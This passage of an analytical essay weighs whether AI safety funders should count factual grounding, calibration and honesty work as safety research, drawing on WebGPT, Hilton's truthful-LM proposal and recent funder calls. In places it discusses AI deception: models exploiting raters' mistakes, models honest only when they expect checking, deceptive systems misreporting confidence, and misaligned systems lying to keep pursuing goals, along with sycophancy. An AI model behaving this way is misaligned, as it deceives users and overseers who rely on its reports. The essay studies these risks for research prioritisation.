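If others would have done a project anyway, that can excuse its harm, but it also reduces the credit for its benefits. Habryka complained that people defending RLHF had claimed both that it wouldn't speed up AI much and that nobody else would have done it. The two claims are compatible only if the part of the work that others would have neglected has little commercial value. A defender of WebGPT could say that others would have added search anyway but might not have trained the model on people's judgments of its references.

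On investment, Hilton relied on Ajeya Cotra's argument in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra estimated that AI as a whole received about 100 times as much money as the practical alignment work she was proposing. If alignment work receives $100 million and AI receives $10 billion, an extra $1 million increases alignment funding by 1 percent. To increase AI investment by the same percentage, that $1 million would have to attract another $100 million. Cotra thought this possible but unlikely, since investors were already excited and companies were already trying to excite them more.

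The later dispute over ChatGPT can be used to check this. If RLHF deserves half the credit for a 2 to 5 percent increase in AI investment, it increased that investment by 1 to 2.5 percent. RLHF was probably a much larger share of alignment research than that, so it passes Cotra's test even on Habryka's figures. But under that test, 1 percent more alignment research is enough to offset 1 percent more AI investment. Someone who thinks safety is already far behind has no reason to accept that tradeoff.

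Cotra also warned that exciting demonstrations attract more investment than written arguments do. Hilton advised being especially careful about publishing and deploying this kind of research, because truthful models are economically valuable.

### How search became a product

Search and tools became commercial products within a year and a half of the WebGPT paper.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | Facebook releases an open-source chatbot that searches the internet |
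| December 2021 | OpenAI publishes WebGPT |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT without web search |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology |
| March 2023 | OpenAI announces browsing, citations and other tools for ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | OpenAI makes browsing available to all paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes a browser much like WebGPT's. It was text-based, used Bing, showed its sources and could not submit forms. OpenAI credited WebGPT as an inspiration, along with Facebook's BlenderBot 2, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's GopherCite, another model that cites evidence. At least three of WebGPT's 18 authors, Hilton, Schulman and Christina Kim, helped turn the research system into a product by working on the plugins.

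Others could also have connected language models to search. Microsoft had already invested billions of dollars and released its own search chatbot (CMSWire, 2023). It was using OpenAI's models, so this was not a fully independent effort, but it had its own search engine and a strong reason to combine it with those models. WebGPT probably brought commercial search chatbots forward by months at most, though nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

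Hilton's view of replaceability therefore fits the feedback method better than it fits search. His concern about investment also proved reasonable. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported research suggesting that models with tools would have much greater economic effects than models without them. It also presented web research as promising for "scalable alignment" and said that references would help users check answers. The same feature could serve both commercial and safety purposes, so a company had reason to build it whatever its safety value.

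OpenAI began the launch cautiously, giving access to a small group, testing for misuse and planning to expand gradually. The first tools included the browser, a program for running code, and services from a dozen outside partners, among them Expedia, Instacart and Slack. Seven weeks later, Neowin's *OpenAI brings 70+ ChatGPT plugins and web search* (2023) reported that every Plus subscriber could use them.

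### When reliability leads to wider use

Companies can also increase total risk if they use a system more because it is safer. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when they feel better protected, such as driving faster when their car has better brakes.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent 100 tasks a month and it makes a harmful error in 10 percent of them. Grounding halves the error rate, and the company triples the number of tasks:

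before: 100 × 0.10 = 10 errors

after: 300 × 0.05 = 15 errors

If grounding halves a model's error rate and people then use the model three times as much, each task is safer, but the total number of errors rises by half. The total falls only if use less than doubles. If the new tasks are also more important, such as approving payments instead of drafting letters, harm can rise even when the number of errors falls.

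The change may still be worthwhile even if total harm rises. The agent now completes 285 tasks without a harmful error, up from 90, and some of them may replace work in which people also made mistakes. The company would also have to know how much use would have grown anyway. If use would have doubled without better grounding, the agent would have made 20 harmful errors instead of 15, so grounding prevents five.

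Users may also check the agent's work less. Suppose they check 60 percent of it at first and catch every error they check. They miss 4 of the 10 errors in the first 100 tasks. If the error rate halves but they then check only 10 percent, they miss 4.5 of the 5 errors. Harm rises slightly even though the company has not given the agent any more work.

There is some evidence that unreliability delays deployment. Schulman told Patel that early versions of GPT-4, tested in 2022, sometimes gave amazing answers but hallucinated and behaved erratically, so they were not ready for release. Cotra likewise expected that a product would have to be fairly reliable to be commercially viable. Improving reliability could therefore speed up deployment a great deal, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

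Factors other than reliability also limit how much people use models. Schulman expected use to grow considerably even if models stopped improving, because people were still working out how to fit them into their jobs. So a rise in use after grounding improves can't all be due to that improvement.

Competition may make it harder to keep people in charge. Patel suggested that companies that kept people involved in important decisions might lose to those that didn't. Schulman replied that regulation would then be necessary, and that companies run by AI might do better most of the time but be more likely to fail badly. Better average accuracy would encourage these companies to delegate more to AI, but might not prevent their worst failures.

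Li and Aral found that even broken links raise trust, which suggests that people could delegate more to AI even if it became no more reliable. But they did not measure whether people gave AI more work or riskier work.

A company could measure this directly by giving a random half of its customers a better-grounded agent and the rest the old one. It would then need to compare how many tasks each group delegated, how much was at stake in them, and how many errors nobody caught.

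## Whether safety programmes should count grounding as safety work

Even if a grounding project would barely speed up AI progress, a safety programme still has to decide whether to fund it, because the same money could go to other work, such as testing whether a model has hidden aims.

### Truthful models as practice

Jacob Hilton made the most detailed case for funding grounding as safety work. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), he proposed that researchers build language models that are useful for many tasks, compete with the best models of their time, and rarely state negligent falsehoods. He thought researchers could do this within a few years, and that it would be good practice for aligning AGI because the two problems have a similar structure.

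Negligent falsehoods and misaligned AGI are both problems with how a system uses its abilities. Language models also deal with almost any subject, so developers can't prepare for each situation separately. In both cases, a safe system has to be competitive, or people will use a less safe one instead.

Supervision also breaks down in a similar way, because rewarding answers that people approve of works only while people can spot the errors. Hilton saw early signs of this limit in WebGPT. He expected work on truthful models to lead researchers to methods that AGI would also need, such as having models criticise one another's answers or debate in front of a human judge. Researchers would also have to keep models truthful in situations that their training did not cover, and decide how the models should answer controversial questions.

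Hilton set a provisional two-part target. In ordinary use, 99.9 percent of the model's unhedged claims should not be negligent falsehoods. In addition, 90 percent of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should be unable to make it state a negligent falsehood within ten back-and-forth messages.

This standard is demanding, but it still allows many errors. If each answer contains ten unhedged claims, and each claim has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being a negligent falsehood, about 1 percent of answers would contain at least one. Someone who read 100 such answers would have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one falsehood (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Hilton noted that the standard for AGI would have to be stricter, because a single failure could be bad enough to matter.

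He thought the work would be most useful, compared with other alignment research, if AI able to transform society arrived in about 10 to 40 years, resembled today's deep learning, and developed gradually enough for safety researchers to keep pace and catch problems early. His other conditions were that aligning this AI would not require vastly more theory, and that much of the risk would come from something other than AI that seeks power, such as AI persuasion or social upheaval.

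The assumption about time looks weakest now. By 2025, many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, according to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for safety research from a large funder now named Coefficient Giving. That is close to the early end of Hilton's range, and practice is worth less if people have little time to use what they learn from it. Hilton also had in mind an assistant that only exchanged text, without real-world side effects, whereas the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents that took actions.

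Hilton thought that projects designed to test one particular alignment method were plausibly the most valuable at the time, because researchers could aim them more carefully at the problem. He wanted a mixture of those projects and the kind he proposed. By his reasoning, a programme with enough money for only one kind has reason to choose projects that test a particular alignment method.

### Questions that people can't check

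One commenter on the proposal worried that its success would be misleading. The commenter pictured language models answering a new question by combining what they learned from similar ones. If that is roughly right, simple methods could produce honest answers to nearly all ordinary questions without addressing the hard part of alignment, which concerns situations unlike anything in the training data. People might then conclude that "the alignment problem is like 98% solved".

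Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 980 resemble the training data and 20 do not. A model that is honest on all the familiar questions and none of the others scores 98 percent. A method that fixed half of the unfamiliar cases would be a large advance in alignment, but it would raise the score by only one point. A programme that judged projects by their average score would give that method little credit.

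Hilton agreed that researchers might pay too little attention to unusual situations or to better supervision, and that others might overstate the results. He accepted that the work's value could depend on avoiding these mistakes. His remedy was adversarial training, in which researchers search for tasks that make the model state negligent falsehoods and then train it to do better on them.

The commenter replied that adding difficult examples mostly extends the range of familiar cases, which ordinary machine learning researchers already do. They added that making a model withstand teenagers trying to trick it would help only a little in a future with much more advanced technology. Another commenter compared the danger to raising children, where what keeps a small child believing in Santa stops working when the child grows up.

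In the 2021 call for proposals on truthful and honest AI, Evans had included an experiment that addresses this objection. Researchers would train a model to translate German, Spanish and French into English. They would then train it to answer questions honestly about German and Spanish only, and test whether it was also honest about French. They could widen the gap between training and testing by training on simple Spanish sentences and testing on difficult ones. Researchers would know the right answers but withhold some of them from training to imitate a subject that people can't judge.

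Anthropic's honesty training gave some encouragement of this kind, because it worked even with unrelated examples. But people understood all the situations in the tests, so the result doesn't show that honesty would extend to matters beyond human knowledge. The objection therefore still applies to work that only raises truthfulness scores, though it is much weaker against experiments that deliberately test how far honesty extends.

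### Better public judgement

Truthful AI could also be worth funding for its effect on society, whether or not it helps anyone learn to align AGI. Evans and colleagues point out that social norms and laws against defamation, perjury and fraud limit lying by people, while AI systems increasingly make sophisticated statements. They argue that standards for AI can be more precise than those for people, and they want institutions that evaluate systems before and after release. In a forum post presenting their paper, they say that there may be limited time to set such standards, and that better ones could help people understand the world and coordinate.

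More recent work on "AI for epistemics" (AI that helps people form accurate beliefs and reason well) connects this to catastrophic risk. Its supporters argue that hardly anyone in power wants an AI takeover, so much of the danger comes from people misjudging how likely one is. An AI that made good forecasts, or showed an official where an argument failed, could then reduce the risk without making any other system safer.

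This argument is a reason to prefer particular abilities to general ones. It is better for an AI to be good at persuading people of true claims than of any claim at all. Suppose a model convinces 60 percent of listeners when its claim is true and 50 percent when it is false. If a new version convinces 80 and 75 percent, it is better at persuading people of the truth, but the gap between true and false claims has shrunk from 10 points to 5. A programme concerned with public judgement should measure that gap as well as accuracy.

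Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning gives a similar reason for funding such tools. The funder expects leaders to face many high-stakes decisions about AI, plausibly under time pressure, and to make serious mistakes. The tools would help only if they changed those leaders' decisions. Hilton gave social benefits as one reason for his own proposal, but called them somewhat speculative because society is so complex.

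### Who decides what is true

A truthfulness standard gives power to whoever judges whether statements are true. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could take over the evaluation and use it for censorship and propaganda. A participant in *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online discussion with the authors, asked whether the paper might inspire politicians and company heads to put more pressure on AI systems to believe false things or lie about their beliefs.

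One answer is to have several evaluators. In an online discussion of the paper by Evans and colleagues, one participant suggested that standards could be voluntary and that people could choose among competing evaluators. Another feared that this would divide the internet into rival regimes of censorship and propaganda, though several would be slightly better than one. Competition protects people from a single official truth, but an evaluator could win customers by certifying whatever they already believe.

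Even an honest evaluator may hold back new ideas. Evans suggests that a system might still count as truthful if it repeats an expert consensus that later proves wrong. It is harder to judge a system that is right when the experts are wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors would have rejected the claim that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. A strict evaluator at that time might have penalised a system for making that claim, and developers would have trained the next one to agree with the doctors. A standard would do less damage if it let a system report the consensus and then give its own view, with its reasons and confidence.

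A standard that covers only false statements also misses true ones that mislead. An assistant selling a loan could accurately describe the low first-year payments and leave out that they rise in the second year. If regulators forbade only false statements, a company that profited from misleading people could train its assistant to mislead by omission. A certificate of truthfulness might even make customers less careful. The standard would still remove outright falsehoods, but evaluators would also have to test what people believe after talking to the system.

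These problems are smallest where an official answer exists, as with voting deadlines, and where evaluators measure honesty, because they then compare a model's statements with one another and don't have to settle a disputed subject. The problems are a reason to be careful about regulation, but a weaker objection to research, because a laboratory can study why models lie without deciding what the public should believe.

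### What funders and official reports do

In the 2021 call, Evans treated most work on factual grounding as safety research. Evans asked for systems that are "highly competent and do not lie to humans" and listed many ways to build them, including web search, carefully annotated training texts, human ratings and calibrated statements of uncertainty. Evans also invited studies of how truthful models remain when they have another objective, such as selling a product.

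By 2025, some funders had become more selective. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Its guide to the call's 21 research areas (Open Philanthropy, 2025) gives priority to studying inputs that make models break their developers' rules, but only if the models do so competently and in pursuit of a goal. Cases where models "merely hallucinate" do not qualify because the funder expects these failures to disappear as models become more capable.

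Research on honesty could still qualify. In another area, the guide lists a study of how models handle conflicts between honesty and helpfulness as an example of suitable work. A further area covers models that learn to exploit human raters' mistakes, which can include giving false answers that look right. The funder was therefore much more interested in false statements that a model makes for a reason than in those it makes from ignorance.

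The British government's Alignment Project chose a similar focus. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* aims to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, and to design systems that don't attempt them. A model that reports its plans honestly could serve either goal, but a chatbot with a better search engine would be much harder to justify. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

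Coefficient Giving took an intermediate position in its call on forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026. It expected companies to reduce hallucinations without its funding, and to stop their research tools from inventing academic papers and court cases. It wanted to fund work on subtler errors that don't hurt sales, such as measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and whether its answers change when someone rewords a question to favor one side. Another project would ask a model why it gave an answer, change the factor it named, and see whether the answer changed.

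The funder also considered whether this work would speed up AI, and judged the net effect more likely to be positive because the sums were modest and the projects concerned particular uses rather than basic improvements to models. It planned to award $8–10 million, a fifth to a quarter of the budget for the 2025 technical call, with forecasting included. Later in February it announced that it was closing its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer projects than planned.

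The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad official review of the evidence on AI risks, makes a related distinction in its chapter on malfunctions. One part of the chapter lists hallucination under "reliability challenges", together with failures of reasoning and tool use. The other part covers loss of control and mentions false information as something a misaligned system might produce to keep pursuing its goal.

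| Programme or document | Treatment of grounding |
|---|---|
| Evans, 2021 call | Includes retrieval, calibration, honesty and truthfulness in general |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 technical call | Excludes mere hallucination from a priority area; includes some work on honesty elsewhere |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Asks how projects would prevent dangerous actions by misaligned systems |
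| Coefficient Giving, call closed in 2026 | Leaves ordinary hallucination to companies; includes calibration, consistency, sycophancy and fact-checking tools |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan | Leaves mistakes to ordinary AI development |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Treats hallucination as a reliability problem, separate from loss of control |

These decisions are compatible with taking hallucinations seriously. A report on AI risks should describe every important way AI causes harm, while a funder has to ask what an extra grant would change. Hallucination can therefore belong in a safety report even if work to reduce it would be a poor use of a safety budget.

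### The case against inclusion

Companies already have strong reasons to make their products accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that hallucinations have generally become less likely since January 2025, though systems still often make mistakes on complex tasks. It also says that companies have deployed AI much more widely because it is more reliable, which supports the earlier concern that safer tasks can lead to more use.

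Safety grants are scarce. AISI received more than 800 applications for the Alignment Project's first round, and about one in 13 led to a grant. If a retrieval project had won one of those grants, it would have displaced a proposal that companies might have had less reason to fund.

But commercial pressure removes only the errors that customers notice and dislike. Coefficient Giving points out that mild sycophancy often makes users happier, so the market may reward it. A confident wrong answer can also satisfy a customer who never learns that it was wrong. The argument from commercial interest is strong for obvious errors but weak for flattery, hidden uncertainty and undetected lies.

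Calling grounding "safety work" can mislead people even when the work is useful. Suppose a company spends half of its safety budget on better search and reports that false answers have fallen by 40 percent. Both figures could be correct, but an outsider might conclude that the company had become much better at controlling misaligned systems. Companies and funders could prevent this by reporting reliability work separately from misalignment work, much as the international report discusses the two risks separately.

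Reliability would still matter if alignment budgets excluded it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. It also warns that failures by agents can do more damage than failures by chatbots, because people have fewer chances to intervene. In most cases, the company that sells the system or the hospital that uses it should pay to reduce these failures, since they benefit when it works and are better placed to test it on real work.

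A strict division would also cause problems, because nobody can always tell in advance whether a failure is a mistake or misalignment. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that there is no sharp line between competent and incompetent failures, and Anthropic at first misjudged its agents' attacks on real systems. A programme that rejected every project about false beliefs might never have funded the investigation that corrected this misjudgement. It is better to fund the diagnosis of such failures and leave routine repair to companies.

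### Three criteria and four projects

A safety programme can compare proposals by asking how neglected the work is, how far its safety gain can be separated from gains in capability, and how directly it reduces severe harm. A simple formula shows how these fit together. Let *B* be the harm that a project prevents, *C* the harm it adds by making systems more capable, and *r* the chance that others would have done the same work at the same time. Then:

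expected net benefit = (1 − *r*) × (*B* − *C*)

A direct link to severe harm raises *B*, good separation keeps *C* low, and neglect means *r* is low. To illustrate with invented numbers, a retrieval project that prevents 10 units of harm, adds 6 and has a 90 percent chance of being done anyway has an expected benefit of 0.1 × (10 − 6) = 0.4. An honesty project that prevents 5 units, adds 1 and has a 30 percent chance of being done anyway has an expected benefit of 0.7 × (5 − 1) = 2.8, seven times as much.

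Under the same formula, a project does harm if *C* is larger than *B*, and more harm the less likely others are to do it, so neglectedness is not a reason to take on such a project. If others would copy only part of the work, the programme should apply the formula to each part separately.

The ratings below show how the criteria apply to four sample projects. They are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, so a programme could reasonably change one or two.

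| Project | Neglected? | Separable from capability? | Linked to severe harm? | Should a safety programme pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval quality: finding better documents | No | Hardly | Weakly | Usually not |
| Calibrated abstention: declining to answer when unsure | Partly | Mostly | Indirectly | Yes, for selected projects |
| Honesty under pressure: telling the truth despite a reason to lie | Partly | Mostly | Directly | Yes, as a priority |
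| Tool-use training: completing more tasks with software | No | No | Strongly, in both directions | No, except for training in restraint |

Retrieval is a weak candidate for safety work because search companies and AI developers already compete to improve it, and better documents improve answers for every purpose. A programme could still fund retrieval tools that help people supervise AI, such as one that checks citations or shows raters the evidence a model left out, if the team measures how many more errors raters catch.

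Calibrated abstention is a closer case. Tests that reward guessing give companies a reason to neglect it, though customers also value a system that recognises its limits. Whether it prevents severe harm depends on where people use it. A trivia chatbot that says "I don't know" prevents little harm, but an agent that stops and asks before changing a hospital's records could prevent a lot. However, calibration mainly helps with mistakes. A deceptive system could estimate its own confidence accurately and still misreport it.

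A programme should therefore favor abstention projects that involve consequential actions, and check how often the system refuses when it could have helped.

Honesty under pressure is the most clearly relevant to preventing severe harm, because overseers may one day depend on a system's account of its plans. Anthropic's results suggest that honesty can improve independently of knowledge. Developers already do some of this work, but they also benefit when a model pleases its users, so outside funding could still help.

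Training may teach a model to be honest only where it expects someone to check. A good proposal would therefore train on some kinds of pressure, test on others, and include cases where the model has no sign that anyone could detect a lie. It would also report capability scores before and after training. If honesty improved only in situations close to the training examples, the objection to Hilton's proposal would apply to this project too.

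Training agents to use tools fails on both neglectedness and separability. It matters a great deal for severe harm, but it makes harmful plans work better along with useful ones. The exception is training that rewards restraint, such as training on the impossible tasks that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5's final training. A company that sells agents has reason to worry that such tasks will make its agents give up too easily, so outside researchers could usefully study how to teach an agent to stop at a real limit but keep working when a task is merely difficult.
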